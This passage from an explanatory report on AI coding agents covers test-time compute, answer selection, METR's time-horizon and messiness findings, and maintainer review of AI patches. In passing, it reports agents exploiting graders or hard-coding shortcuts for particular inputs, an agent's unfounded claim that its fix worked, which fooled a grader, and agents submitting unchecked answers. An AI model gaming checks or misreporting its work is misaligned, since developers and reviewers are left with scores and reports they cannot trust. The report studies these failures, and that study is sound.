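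The two selectors worked well together because they made different mistakes. For most issues, fewer than 20% of the new tests distinguished the best-looking wrong fixes from the right ones. Many tests didn't reproduce the bug, and others rejected the correct repair. The learned grader could separate fixes that passed the same tests, but it relied heavily on what the agent had written about its own work. In one example, it approved a wrong fix after the agent announced that the fix worked. When Jain and colleagues gave it only the final code, its result dropped to 37.6%.

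Better checking also helped more than extra attempts. With 16 attempts per issue, the success rate was 47.6%. Five more attempts raised it to 48.4%, while five more rounds of test writing instead raised it to 49.3%.

Selecting a correct program is easier when a task comes with good examples. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Language Models Gain from Test-Time Computation?*, had five inexpensive models each make three attempts at 100 contest problems, which include sample inputs and outputs. Of the 500 sets of three attempts, 457 contained a correct program, and in 453 of those, running the programs on the samples was enough to pick a correct one. When the model that wrote the programs also judged them, the total fell to 376. Much of that loss occurred because the system submitted nothing when the judge gave no usable choice. Submitting the first available program in those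 cases raised the total to 437. Selecting with the samples still did better, and it cost less because it didn't require a judge.

Bug reports seldom include such samples, so researchers have looked for other ways to guide an agent. Han, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-TRACE*, used step-by-step scoring. For each issue, one model writes a checklist, such as which files are likely to matter and what kind of change to expect. A scoring model then uses the checklist to rate the agent's possible next actions. They compared this with single attempts and with several full attempts on SWE-bench Verified:

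| Method | Model with 4 billion parameters | Model with 30 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 38.9% in 19 minutes | 63.5% in 22 minutes |
| Several full attempts | 40.2% in 54 minutes | 69.9% in 64 minutes |
| Step-by-step scoring | 40.7% in 32 minutes | 71.2% in 37 minutes |

For the larger model, the advantage over full attempts is only about six issues out of 500, which could be chance, but the time saved is substantial. Scoring gained the larger model almost 8 points and the smaller one less than 2. A plausible reason is that the scoring model can only choose among actions the agent proposes, and a weak agent may propose no good ones.

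Step-by-step scoring also needed training data. Han and colleagues trained the scoring model on pairs of attempts, with one ranked above the other either because only that one had passed the tests or because another model rated the agent's way of working higher. Extra computing power at the time of use therefore replaced some of the agent's training, but only after the researchers had trained the scoring model to guide the agent.

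### Whether more tokens still help

In METR's 2025 work, extra spending stopped improving models' performance fairly early. Kwa and colleagues gave each model enough tokens for its success rate to level off. METR later published a chart of performance against cost with its GPT-5 results. In that chart, the agents' performance rose and then leveled off, in some cases after a small fraction of the budget, while people continued to complete longer tasks as they spent more time. A larger budget probably would not have helped those models much on long tasks.

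Even some older models' scores kept rising for longer as computing time increased. *Many Benchmarks Scores Would Appear Much Higher If You Let The AIs Use Adequate Labor* describes METR's first results on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning engineering tasks. The researchers saw steady improvement with more computing and wrongly assumed that it would soon stop.

Newer models level off at larger token budgets. *More compute, more capability*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, reports that raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25% on two software tests, Terminal-Bench and SWE-Bench Pro. SWE-Bench Pro uses long tasks from real repositories. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) tested budgets beyond the largest that evaluators usually allow. On SWE-Bench Pro, going from 16 million to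 30 million tokens added 0.3 percentage points. On Terminal-Bench, going from 7.3 million to 10 million added 1.3 points, and all six models were still improving at the limit. Most of the available gain in software therefore seems to come within budgets that are already common.

On SWE-Bench Pro, models usually began repeating their answers before they ran out of tokens. McFadyen and colleagues let each agent submit as many answers as it liked, but stopped it after three nearly identical answers in a row. When agents got no feedback, 92% of the unsolved runs ended this way. Resubmission added 14.4 points on average, mostly within the first three or four submissions. Telling agents whether each answer was correct increased the gain from 12.7 points to 16.0. These figures count a task as solved if any submission was correct, so they partly assume a perfect method for choosing the correct submission.

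Splitting the same budget among ten shorter attempts raised success from 67.3% to 70.1% on SWE-Bench Pro and from 65.7% to 72.0% on Terminal-Bench, again with perfect selection. Splitting the budget tended to help newer models less, because they made better use of one long attempt.

Larger token budgets help more in cybersecurity, where a working break-in is easy to confirm. AISI found that recent models could make good use of 10 to 50 times the usual number of tokens. For the best models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens lengthened the 80% time horizon from about 2 hours to 14.

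Longer jobs also need more tokens even when everything goes well. AISI estimates that the minimum number of tokens grows in proportion to the time a person would take, raised to a power between 0.7 and 1, so the minimum for a job ten times as long is 5 to 10 times as high. Curves may now flatten at larger token budgets partly because models can complete longer jobs, which a budget that was ample in 2025 would cut short.

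Models still fail at some tasks even with very large computing budgets. MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, allows up to 10 billion tokens per attempt on its leaderboard, and Epoch AI describes one run that lasted 19 days and cost $2,600. When the benchmark came out, the top score was 56%, and The Decoder reported that every model failed on the most complex programs. These tasks are about as easy to check as any in software, and models have probably seen the original programs in training, so the failures must have some other cause, perhaps the difficulty of keeping a large design consistent over millions of tokens.

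### Turning successful attempts into training data

Extra computing time per task can also help make the next model better. A developer runs a model many times on the same task, keeps the attempts that pass the tests, and trains the next model on them. If the model succeeds in one attempt out of ten, 64 attempts will almost certainly include some successes. The next model may succeed far more often on its first try, and the developer can repeat the process with harder tasks.

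On average, a successful attempt costs the price of each attempt divided by the chance of success. The gotree rebuild cost $251. At that price per attempt, a success would cost about $840 if the chance were 30% and about $25,000 if it were 1%, while no budget would be enough if the chance were zero.

The failure curves described earlier give different estimates of how quickly the number of attempts per success rises on longer jobs. For a job ten times as long as the model's horizon, a constant risk of failure implies about 1,000 attempts per success. Hamilton's curve implies only about 16, which would let a developer collect successes on jobs much longer than the model can usually complete. But that curve may only reflect a mix of easy and hard tasks. If so, extra attempts would mostly produce more records of the easy ones.

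*R2E-Gym* gives an idea of how many tasks are lost when a model trains only on successful attempts. Jain and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempt 4,578 tasks and kept its successes to train their own model. The 3,321 successful attempts covered only 2,048 tasks. The other 55% of the tasks contributed nothing, though the model could presumably have learned the most from them.

Developers can train a model even on tasks that it can't solve alone. Han and colleagues used planted bugs with known locations, which helped them pick the agent's best action at every step while generating training data. Their larger model solved 59.2% of SWE-bench Verified after training on the resulting records, compared with 56.4% after training on ordinary successful attempts, and it used 29% fewer tokens. During reinforcement learning, they also used checklists to give failed attempts partial credit, for example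 for finding the right file, so that the model could learn even from a batch with no successes. The checklists raised the larger model's score from 61.1% to 63.5%.

Both methods depend on knowing something about what a good repair looks like. Without that knowledge, a developer might have to let a model decide which attempts to keep. If that model were the judge with 60% accuracy, 61% of the attempts it kept would be wrong. Making more attempts would enlarge the collection without reducing the share that are wrong.

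### When computing power can replace data

Extra computing can replace much of the training data when a task has a check that is reliable and easy to run. If a model occasionally succeeds at porting software to another language, a developer with thorough tests doesn't need demonstrations from engineers, because the tests will find those successes. *Scaling Environments and Verifiers for Software Engineering Agents*, a thesis from Berkeley, includes the translation of a large library from C into Rust, a language that prevents many memory errors. Checking the result against millions of inputs helped models do what they could not do in a single try. But the thesis finds that strong checks did not close the gap on the hardest coding tasks. Some agents exploited the grader or wrote shortcuts for particular inputs, so the check must also be hard to fool.

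Yang, Li and colleagues found no such benefit when agents carried out everyday tasks in simulated apps, where actions had lasting effects. When DeepSeek V4.1 Flash reviewed its own progress every two turns, the number of tasks it completed fell from 78 to 55 out of 160. Comparing several plans before starting raised its total only to 82. Claude Opus 5.5, a stronger model, completed 148 with one attempt at each. The other cheap models did even worse than DeepSeek, although two of them often failed to produce a usable plan or choice, so their results are weak evidence on whether planning helps. On these tasks, using a better model helped far more than giving a weaker one extra computing time. The gap may come from training data, model size or better algorithms, and this comparison can't separate their effects.

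Repeated attempts are also harder in real work because some actions have lasting effects. An agent can try eight repairs on copies of the billing system, but it can't send customers eight sets of corrected invoices and keep the best.

Even on copies, someone has to decide which repair is right. Suppose that takes a maintainer two hours per attempt. Checking eight attempts would then take 16 hours, which could be longer than fixing the fault by hand. If the developer wanted 1,000 correct repairs as training data, and 30% of the attempts were correct, the maintainers would have to check about 3,300 attempts. That would take roughly 6,700 hours, or more than three years of full-time work. Cheaper tokens would not reduce the checking time in either case. A model that could judge such repairs reliably would ease both shortages, but training one would require many repairs that people had already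 labeled as good or bad.

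## Benchmark tasks rated for messiness

The billing fault is messy because it is hard to check, the complaint is vague, the system keeps changing while the agent works, and a wrong correction may reach customers. In a 2025 paper, METR researchers tried to measure how much such features hurt agents' performance. They counted the features in about a hundred benchmark tasks and compared the counts with the agents' results.

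### Sixteen yes-or-no questions

Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that they expected to be more common in real work than in benchmark tasks and to affect how well agents perform. Two contractors and a researcher marked each property as present or absent in each task, leaving out the very short tasks that take a person under a minute. The number of properties present is the task's messiness score, from 0 to 16. Here are six of the properties, with the billing fault as an illustration:

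| Property | What the raters asked | In the billing fault |
|---|---|---|
| No provided verification | Must the agent do real work to check its own answer? | Nobody has a list of correct invoices. |
| Scoring not fully described | Does missing information about the scoring leave the agent unsure what to do? | The company hasn't said whether speed or thoroughness matters more. |
| Implicit requirements | Could a solution meet the stated conditions and still be useless, and does the scoring check for this? | The code corrects only the invoices in the complaint. |
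| Irreversible mistakes | Is a fairly weak professional more than 20% likely to do permanent damage in the first half of the work? | A wrong correction goes out to customers. |
| Dynamic environment | Does the setting change in ways that matter even if the agent does nothing? | New invoices and payments keep arriving. |
| Difficult counterfactuals | Is it hard to tell whether the agent's own actions caused an effect? | Totals fall after a repair, but prices also changed that week. |

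The other properties include an opponent that exploits mistakes, several processes that the agent must coordinate in real time, and a limited resource, such as a fixed number of guesses.

On these definitions, the port from one language to another would score 1 or 2. The billing fault would score about 6 if the agent worked on a copy of the system and about 10 if it worked on the live one. METR's tasks had a mean score of 3.2. Some were about as messy as the billing fault on a copy, but none scored above 8, so none were as messy as the fault on the live system. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

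Adding up the properties gives them all equal weight, though they probably aren't equally important. One of the 16 is whether the task comes from real life, which doesn't in itself make a task harder. Some properties are also worse in combination. An agent that can't check its work may recover from a mistake it discovers later, but not if the mistake was irreversible.

### The cost of one more point

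Longer tasks also tend to be messier, so Kwa and colleagues used each model's time horizon to predict its success rate on tasks of a given length, then compared the prediction with the actual rate. On average, each extra point of messiness lowered success by about 8.1 percentage points. If the predicted rate is 60% for a task of average messiness, an equally long task with two more messy properties would have a success rate of about 44%.

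The 8.1-point penalty measures how much worse messiness is for agents than for people. METR measures a task's length by how long people take, so messiness that slows people down also makes the task count as longer. In the document-search task described earlier, people took more than twice as long when the researchers gave files meaningless names. If an agent's success rate fell only as much as expected for a task of that longer length, the drop would not count toward the penalty.

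The agents' records suggest why performance might be worse. Kwa and colleagues read 32 failed runs by o1 and found that in half of them the agent abandoned the task early by submitting a nonsensical or unchecked answer. Two of the hardest tasks for their length asked agents to work out a hidden function when each test of the function counted against them. In another task, agents had to open a file in an unknown encoding. They tried one encoding after another and never ran the standard command that would have identified it.

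A penalty of 8.1 percentage points means that each extra point of messiness shortens the time horizon by roughly 30%. Four points shorten it to a little over a fifth of its length, a loss of about 2.2 doublings, or 15 months of progress at the average pace from 2019 to 2025 and 8 months at the pace METR measured in late 2026. To get these figures, the penalty is first converted to log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where it is about 0.32 near a 50% success rate. METR's curve is a straight line on that scale, and its slope comes from the fact that horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter than at 50%. The conversion is rough and assumes that the penalty has stayed the same in newer models.

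Messiness scores explain only about a quarter of the variation among tasks that length leaves unexplained (R² = 0.251). Some of the rest is chance, but models tended to do unexpectedly well or badly on the same tasks. The differences between actual and predicted performance had an average correlation of 0.38 across pairs of models. The tasks must therefore differ in other ways that matter to most models, and an obvious candidate is how well they match the training data.

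The penalty may also include some of the effect of length. To fit its curve, METR assumes that difficulty rises steadily with length, but Fithian found this to be wrong for tasks of 2 to 30 minutes. The curve could therefore overestimate success on the longest tasks. Because those tasks are often the messiest, the shortfall would look like an effect of messiness. The lengths of the longest tasks are also uncertain. METR (2026) expanded its suite to 228 tasks in January, including 31 that take eight hours or more, but it had timed people on only 5 of those 31.

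### Why the estimate doesn't extend to messier work

The drop of 8.1 percentage points per point of messiness can't be used to predict how agents would do on much messier tasks. A task with a score of 12, such as a research paper, is 8.8 points above average, which would lower the success rate by 71 percentage points. If length alone predicted 50%, the result would be minus 21%.

A straight line can fairly summarize the scores in the data, which is how Kwa and colleagues use it, but if extended far enough it predicts success rates below zero, which are impossible. An S-shaped curve avoids this problem. The next table compares the line with an S-shaped curve that has the same slope at 50%, assuming that the prediction based on task length is right for tasks of average messiness.

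| Success predicted from length | Score 8, straight line | Score 8, curve | Score 12, straight line | Score 12, curve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 11% | 17% | −21% | 5% |
| 80% | 41% | 46% | 9% | 19% |
| 95% | 56% | 80% | 24% | 52% |

For short tasks that an agent would nearly always complete if they were tidy, the two methods give success rates of 24% and 52% at a messiness score of 12. METR's data can't show which estimate is closer, because no task has a score above 8.

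The curve isn't reliable at a score of 12 either. A task with that score must have several properties that are rare in the benchmark, such as an environment that keeps changing, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how much they matter. The true success rate could be close to zero if these properties make each other's effects worse. It could also be well above the curve if one property, such as having no way to check the work, causes most of the drop in success.

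Kwa and colleagues also caution that they chose the properties partly because they expected models of the time to struggle with them. The measured penalty is therefore larger than it would be for a neutral list of ways in which real work differs from tests, and the scores should predict performance less well for much older or newer models.

A similar list of messiness properties from 2023 might have included "requires the agent to recover from errors". Kwa and colleagues found that a 2023 version of GPT-4 got stuck repeating a failed action in 12 of the 31 failed runs they read, but o1 did so in only 2 of 32. The penalty for that property would have mostly disappeared, though real work would still have required as much recovery from errors. Some of the 16 properties from 2025 may have lost their effect in the same way.

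### Whether messy tasks improve more slowly

If messiness imposes a fixed penalty, agents can keep improving at messy work as fast as at tidy work. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into a tidier and a messier half and compared how fast agents improved on each. On tasks that take a person less than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both halves between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no plateau in the messier half and no evidence that agents were improving much more slowly there.

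This comparison is the paper's best evidence that messiness doesn't slow progress, but it covers a narrow range of tasks. The benchmark has very few short tasks with high messiness scores, so the trend for short messy tasks is uncertain. Even the messier half is not very messy, since the average score for all the tasks is only 3.2. If messiness only starts to slow progress at a score of 9 or 10, this comparison would not show it.

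Equal gains in percentage points also don't mean equal growth in time horizons. On METR's curve, raising the success rate on tasks of a given length from 5% to 45% requires a time horizon about 24 times as long, while raising it from 40% to 80% requires one about 8 times as long. If the messier half started from a lower success rate, which seems likely, its horizon may have grown faster than that of the tidier half. The comparison therefore doesn't suggest a hidden slowdown, but it is too coarse to estimate a growth rate for each half.

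Critics of METR have paid more attention to models' success rates than to how those rates have changed over time. In *Against the METR graph*, published by Transformer, Witkin points out that no model succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half of the tasks. He argues that this should have been METR's main result, because METR accepts that these tasks are closer to what software engineers do.

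The 30% figure matters to anyone who wanted to hand over messy work in early 2025. But the messier half also contains most of the longest tasks, which probably explain much of the low result. Success on the shorter tasks in that half had risen by about 40 points, so it must have reached at least 40%. Witkin also treats messier tasks as simply more realistic, although METR chose the messiness properties partly because they are hard for models.

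The newest models in the 2025 paper are OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, released in April of that year. The horizon of o3 was about 110 minutes. A ceiling of 30% for models of that generation doesn't show how well the models of late 2026 do on the same tasks, or how quickly they improved.

Todd (2026) makes the general version of this reply in *“Unverifiable” tasks won’t stop AI progress*. He argues that people who expect AI to stay weak at hard-to-check work confuse being worse at it with improving slowly. He thinks AI is only a couple of years behind on such work, although he accepts that a few abilities, including research taste and creative writing, may be improving more slowly than average. He also thinks ease of checking is a matter of degree, so the usual training methods still work but take longer when checking is hard.

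Witkin responds to the argument about growth by saying that errors in the human times might distort the trend as well as the level. By his estimate, METR had about three successful timings per task, from people it recruited mainly through its employees' contacts and paid by the hour. Engineers with the right expertise might finish the long tasks much faster but take about the same time on the short ones. The real range of task lengths would then be narrower, and horizons would have grown more slowly than METR reported.

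ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested part of this by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through METR's calculation. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. METR may also have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which could change the doubling time, but the data did not allow a test of this.

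The criticism of the timings seems to cast less doubt on the overall trend than on the exact horizons. The trend for messy tasks is less certain than the overall trend because it is based on fewer tasks and a narrow range of scores.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that the gap between benchmarks and real work is growing. OpenAI and Google measured models' time horizons on their own internal work. Naam estimated horizons for the same models from a general index of AI capabilities, using the index's past relationship to METR's results. At 80% success, his estimates are 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. He also finds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the estimates predict.

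If the gap really is growing, messiness imposes a growing penalty rather than a fixed one. But the benchmark figures in Naam's comparison are extrapolated, not measured by testing those models on METR's tasks. If the extrapolation rises too quickly, the gap would appear to grow even if agents were improving equally fast at both kinds of work.

### Asking a model to find the cause

METR's 16 properties mostly describe the setting of a task, not whether models had practised anything like it. In 2026 a researcher with access to METR's task data tried to compare the two kinds of property by having OpenAI's GPT-5.4 rate the longer tasks on about 25 factors. GPT-5.4 entered each task's environment with the same tools an agent would have. The factors, most of them rated yes or no, included whether the task resembled what leading models had probably trained on, whether an agent could check its score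 with little effort, whether it might have to throw away a half-finished solution, and whether the task needed a new idea.

The researcher then averaged the success of four models (Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.3-Codex) on each task and calculated how far it was above or below what the task's length predicted. The models should have done better than predicted on tasks that resembled their training data if a shortage of data was the main problem, and on tasks that were easy to check if messiness was the main problem.

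Almost none of the factors had a clear effect. The researcher had named three in advance as the most promising, including one for tasks that are easy to check and need no new ideas. Their effects were small and uncertain, and one was the opposite of what was expected. Among the other factors, only one had a statistically significant effect, and it was barely significant on one of three measures. That factor was whether an agent could solve the task by combining approaches it already knew. This result slightly favours the data explanation, but with so many comparisons it could easily be due to chance.

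At first this seems to conflict with the 2025 paper, where messiness explained a quarter of the remaining variation. But that result came from adding up 16 properties. If each contributed equally and independently to an R² of 0.25, then each alone would have a correlation with success of only

√(0.25 / 16) = 0.125

Even with all 228 of METR's tasks, a correlation must be about 0.13 to be distinguishable from chance, or about 0.2 after correcting for testing 25 factors. The researcher used fewer tasks, leaving out the shortest, so the effects from 2025 would have been too small to detect individually.

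The tasks were also too similar to each other to show clearly how ease of checking affects performance. Code can grade all of them, and most involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Among such tasks, "hard to check" may mean that the agent has to write its own test, not that nobody knows the right answer.

GPT-5.4's ratings of how closely tasks resembled the training data were only guesses, since AI companies keep most of that data secret. It rated the tasks without seeing reference solutions, which made it harder to judge how much new thinking each task required, and the researcher checked only some of its ratings. A model that cheated got a score of zero, even on tasks it might have solved honestly. All of these problems would tend to hide a real pattern.

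So the study gives little reason to drop either explanation. The researcher still suspected that the most important factors within this kind of software task were how close the task was to the training data and whether an agent could improve its solution in small steps while watching a score rise. Tasks that allow such stepwise improvement are probably common in training and also inherently easier, which makes the two causes hard to separate.

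### Why tidy tasks are also well-trained tasks

The same difficulty affects every benchmark that code can grade, because such tasks already have the main parts of a training environment. An AI developer could train a model on the tasks if they were public, or build many similar ones if they weren't.

In a note METR published in January 2026, one of the 2025 paper's main authors pointed out that it is hard to design a benchmark whose scores don't overstate real-world performance. Developers train models so heavily on automatically graded tasks that a benchmark designer has to build more realistic graded tasks than the developers have.

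This can produce a messiness penalty even when messiness does no harm. Suppose agents succeed at 70% of the tasks that resemble their training and 40% of those that don't, however messy the tasks are. If 80% of tidy tasks resemble the training but only 30% of messy ones do, agents would succeed at 64% of tidy tasks and 49% of messy ones. A researcher who recorded only messiness would find a 15-point gap, all of it because fewer messy tasks resemble the training.

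Conversely, if messiness were the cause, tidy tasks would still resemble the training data more closely, so a researcher who recorded only the resemblance would conclude that the training data was responsible.

Developers may also aim their training at the abilities that benchmarks test. According to METR, benchmark designers mostly make tasks that models can't do yet but might manage in one or two years. Developers would probably choose similar tasks to train on next, partly because benchmarks show where models are weak and partly because customers look at the scores. Even without cheating, benchmark scores could then rise faster than ability at work that neither the designers nor the developers had chosen.

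A more direct problem is that some tasks may already be in the training data. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 groups of related tasks that METR had taken from HCAST, its main collection of longer tasks. Eleven of those groups consisted of tasks with public solutions, and another ten of public tasks without public solutions. METR keeps most of the collection's tasks private to keep them out of training data, and a public solution doesn't prove that a model memorised it. But if the public tasks are also the tidier ones, memorised answers would account for part of the messiness penalty.

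AI performance can also differ between kinds of work by much more than any messiness penalty METR has measured, for reasons that have little to do with vague goals or weak feedback. METR reports that horizons are 40 to 100 times shorter when a model has to operate a computer by looking at the screen, partly because models see poorly. A model that can't tell which button it is pressing would struggle even with a tidy task that has an exact score. More training data or a better way of processing images might help.

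### MirrorCode as an example

MirrorCode, the program-rebuilding benchmark, is an unusually clear case of a tidy setting combined with plentiful training. Agents do better on it than on METR's time-horizon tasks. METR has suggested that this may be because the tasks come with a precise specification that an agent can check, because AI companies may already be training on similar tasks, or both.

Both follow from the benchmark's design. The original program defines the correct behaviour, so an agent that is unsure how a command should treat an empty file can check what the original does. A developer can make training tasks the same way from any open-source command-line program, and RepoFactory's tasks are already similar.

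The high scores therefore fit both explanations. Agents may do well because they can compare their version with the original thousands of times, which makes the task less messy, or because their training data gave them practice at this kind of rebuilding. They may also need that practice to learn how to use the comparisons, in which case neither would help much without the other.

To change one condition at a time, researchers could keep the program and the hidden tests but replace the exact specification with a user's loose description of what the program does. The program would be as familiar to the model as before, but the agent would have to work out what the user wanted. A sharp drop in success would support the messiness explanation, although the new instructions would also be less like the ones in training. The benchmark's Ada tasks already vary the other condition, keeping the specification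 exact while training data is scarcer.

The hidden-function tasks in METR's older suite could help show whether training data or messiness is the limit. They are messy in one respect, because getting each piece of information uses up some of an agent's resources, but a program can generate and grade any number of them. In 2025 they were among the hardest tasks for their length. If models that practise on thousands of these puzzles become good at new ones, the earlier difficulty was mostly a lack of training. If they remain poor, feedback that uses up resources is a problem in itself. In the experiment where agents trained with unreliable tools and vague customers, training removed a little over a third of the loss in performance, which suggests that both factors may matter.

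### METR's longer and more open-ended tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues added tasks to METR's tests that would take people much longer than those in the old suite, as well as tasks that require more judgment. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities kept improving exponentially but models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgment than at coding.

These results cover much stronger models than the 2025 ratings did, and more of the kinds of work that the old benchmark left out. The messiness explanation predicts the weaker results on judgment, because judgment is hard to check. But the amount of available training probably also falls as checking gets harder. A developer can grade 720 attempts in an hour on one machine if each check takes five seconds, but only one if a check takes an hour. If checking takes a team of experts several weeks, the developer may not be able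 to use the task for reinforcement learning at all.

In one of the judgment tasks, models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR staff considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America. In another task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both tasks test judgment, but developers could train for them in very different ways. For the second, they could ask philosophers to score several thousand arguments and reward a model for agreeing with them. The philosophers would sometimes disagree, and the work would be expensive, but the model would get feedback on each argument within seconds. Todd lists conceptual reasoning among the abilities that may be improving more slowly than average, but his examples of rapid progress on supposedly uncheckable work include a benchmark of more than a thousand conceptual arguments.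 Weak results on such a task may therefore reflect a lack of suitable training more than a lasting limit.

Designing an evaluation is more like the billing fault. Whether METR finds a design useful depends on what its staff have already tried, which risks they worry about and how much they can spend, and an outsider would know little about this. A person new to METR might also fail, so it would help to know how newcomers do with the same instructions. Showing the models METR's past proposals, with the reasons staff accepted or rejected them, would give them some of the missing context. But METR would have to write those reasons down first, and it may not learn whether an evaluation was worth building until it has run it for months.

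## Results from real software projects

The local knowledge that METR's staff have and outsiders lack also matters in ordinary bug fixing. Even when a bug report is clear and the fix is easy to test, the job may take a newcomer most of an afternoon.

### Issues from METR's own repository

The small 2025 test in which contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as maintainers also included AI agents. Kwa and colleagues found that the agents did worse than the maintainers' times would predict, but about as well as the contractors' times would. The models failed in all 30 runs on one issue that took a maintainer five minutes.

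On METR's curve, a model with a one-hour horizon should complete about nine in ten five-minute tasks. If the issue would have taken a newcomer 80 minutes, the predicted success rate drops to a little over four in ten. Thirty failures in a row would still be surprising if the runs were independent, but runs on the same issue tend to fail for the same reason, which here could be a single fact that the maintainer knew.

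Missing context of this kind is a separate problem from a shortage of general data or unpredictability. The contractors were experienced engineers, and more practice on other people's code would probably not have taught them what they needed to know about METR's. The job was also predictable to the maintainer, who could finish it in five minutes. It helps to give the missing context to whoever does the work, for example by writing it down or letting the agent read old discussions. Training a model on the repository might also help, as it did a little with SymPy, but only the project can supply that data.

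The agents did about as well as the contractors' times predicted, so missing context is enough to explain why the agents fell short of the maintainers. The results showed no further penalty for messiness, but there were only a handful of issues, so such a penalty could easily have gone undetected.

Context may become less of a barrier as agents handle longer tasks. Kwa and colleagues suggest that an AI system with a one-month horizon might pick up context as a new employee does. It would still need someone to have recorded the knowledge or be willing to explain it.

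### Whether maintainers would accept the code

Code can pass a project's tests and still not be what its maintainers want. METR first examined this difference in 2025, when its own staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks. The tasks required large changes, and the human solutions averaged more than 500 lines. None of the AI solutions that passed the tests was ready to be merged into the project.

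METR (2026) then ran a bigger comparison with smaller code changes. Four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest reviewed 296 AI patches for 95 issues from SWE-bench Verified, where the human fixes average about 17 lines. The patches came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written each patch.

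The maintainers also reviewed 47 human patches that their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68% of them. METR scored the models relative to this rate, so a model with a 34% acceptance rate would score 50%. On this scale, scores based on maintainers' decisions were about 24 points lower than scores based on tests. Judging by the unadjusted figures, maintainers accepted roughly 37% of the AI patches that passed the tests, a little over half the rate for human patches.

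The maintainers rejected some patches for poor style or for ignoring the project's standards. They rejected others that passed the tests but broke unrelated code or did not fix the bug. These reasons suggest different remedies, because a maintainer's unwritten preferences are specific to the project, while code that breaks another part of the program shows that the tests were too weak.

Models with similar test results also differed in code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on 61 issues and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 63, but maintainers judged GPT-5's code to be substantially worse. Most of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Sonnet 4.5 was also in code quality. The issues and the reviewers' instructions were the same for every model, so the differences must come from the models, most likely from their training. Maintainers of public projects have written many reviews explaining what is wrong with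 a patch, so there is no obvious shortage of data for training models to write better code.

Agents may still be able to satisfy maintainers. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, while the human patches had already been through review. METR thinks better instructions could solve many of the remaining problems. But it also told the maintainers not to mind if a patch lacked new tests, which made the AI patches look better than they would in practice.

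The study gives only weak evidence on whether the gap is growing. Scores from maintainers rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than scores from tests, with a standard error of 5.5. When only the models that were the best of their time are counted, the difference shrinks to 4.1 points a year, with a standard error of 12.1. In scikit-learn, acceptance by maintainers rose faster than test scores. These results are compatible with a gap that is constant, growing or shrinking.

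The newest model in the study, Claude Sonnet 4.5, is more than a year old. More recently, OpenAI found that issue descriptions, merged code and tests in coding benchmarks often don't match, because people wrote them while working together and not as isolated exercises. The tests may accept only one way of fixing a bug. METR looked for this problem and found only one issue in 27 where the tests had rejected a valid patch, so this probably doesn't change the result much.

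Newer models also do much better when nobody has specified exactly what to build. According to Tom's Hardware, Anthropic reports that Claude succeeded on 76% of its hardest, least-specified coding tasks in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. On METR's curve, a horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would have raised success from 26% to only about 49% over that time. The comparison is rough, because success rises more steeply when all the tasks are about equally hard. Still, the gain is hard to reconcile with the view that training can't help agents handle vague instructions.

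### Developers working with AI

In most projects an agent works with a developer who knows the code. METR tested this arrangement in early 2025 with a randomised trial of experienced open-source developers, who took 19% longer to finish issues when they were allowed to use AI tools. The result surprised METR and many others because the best models of the time could already complete about half of SWE-bench Verified on their own.

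Local context is a plausible explanation. Suppose a developer who knows the code can fix a bug by hand in 30 minutes. An agent might write a patch in 5 minutes, but if the developer also spends 10 minutes explaining the problem and 20 checking and repairing the patch, the fix takes 35 minutes, 5 more than doing it by hand. A newcomer who would need several hours to fix the same bug could save a lot of time with the same patch.

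METR's *Progress Report* (2026), summarising a February update, describes new data suggesting that later models speed developers up rather than slow them down. But METR concluded that its trial no longer gave reliable measurements. Some developers refused to take part, or kept certain tasks out of the study, because they expected AI to make the work faster and did not want to do it without AI.

Leaving tasks out of a trial can hide a large effect. For example, a developer might have ten tasks that each take two hours by hand. If AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the rest, it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16. But if she keeps those four tasks out of the trial, the researchers will find no effect.

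Many developers also run several agents at once. If three two-hour tasks run side by side and all finish after three hours, each appears to have taken 50% longer than it would by hand, even though the developer has done six hours of work in three. METR therefore thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than its raw data showed.

Surveys avoid these problems but rely on people's own estimates. In a survey by METR (2026), the median respondent said that AI tools had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on the question, and three times as fast. Respondents also estimated that the tools had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, around when METR was measuring a slowdown in its trial. The survey and the trial covered different people doing different work, so both results could be right, but METR has some doubts about the size of the survey estimates.

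Doing a task faster does not always add much value. An agent can help a developer write a small internal tool much faster, but the company gains little if nobody would otherwise have bothered to build it. The harder parts of the job, such as deciding which repair to the billing system is safe, may take as long as before.

### The Bun rewrite

AI has sped up at least one large project far more than any of these studies suggest. Bun is a program that runs and packages JavaScript software, with more than 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, had written it in Zig, a language that requires programmers to manage memory themselves, and he was tired of the resulting crashes and memory leaks. Rust, another language, catches many memory mistakes before a program runs.

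*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude ported Bun's 535,496 lines of Zig to Rust in 11 days. Sumner estimates that a small team of engineers would have needed a year. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job, and he works at Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

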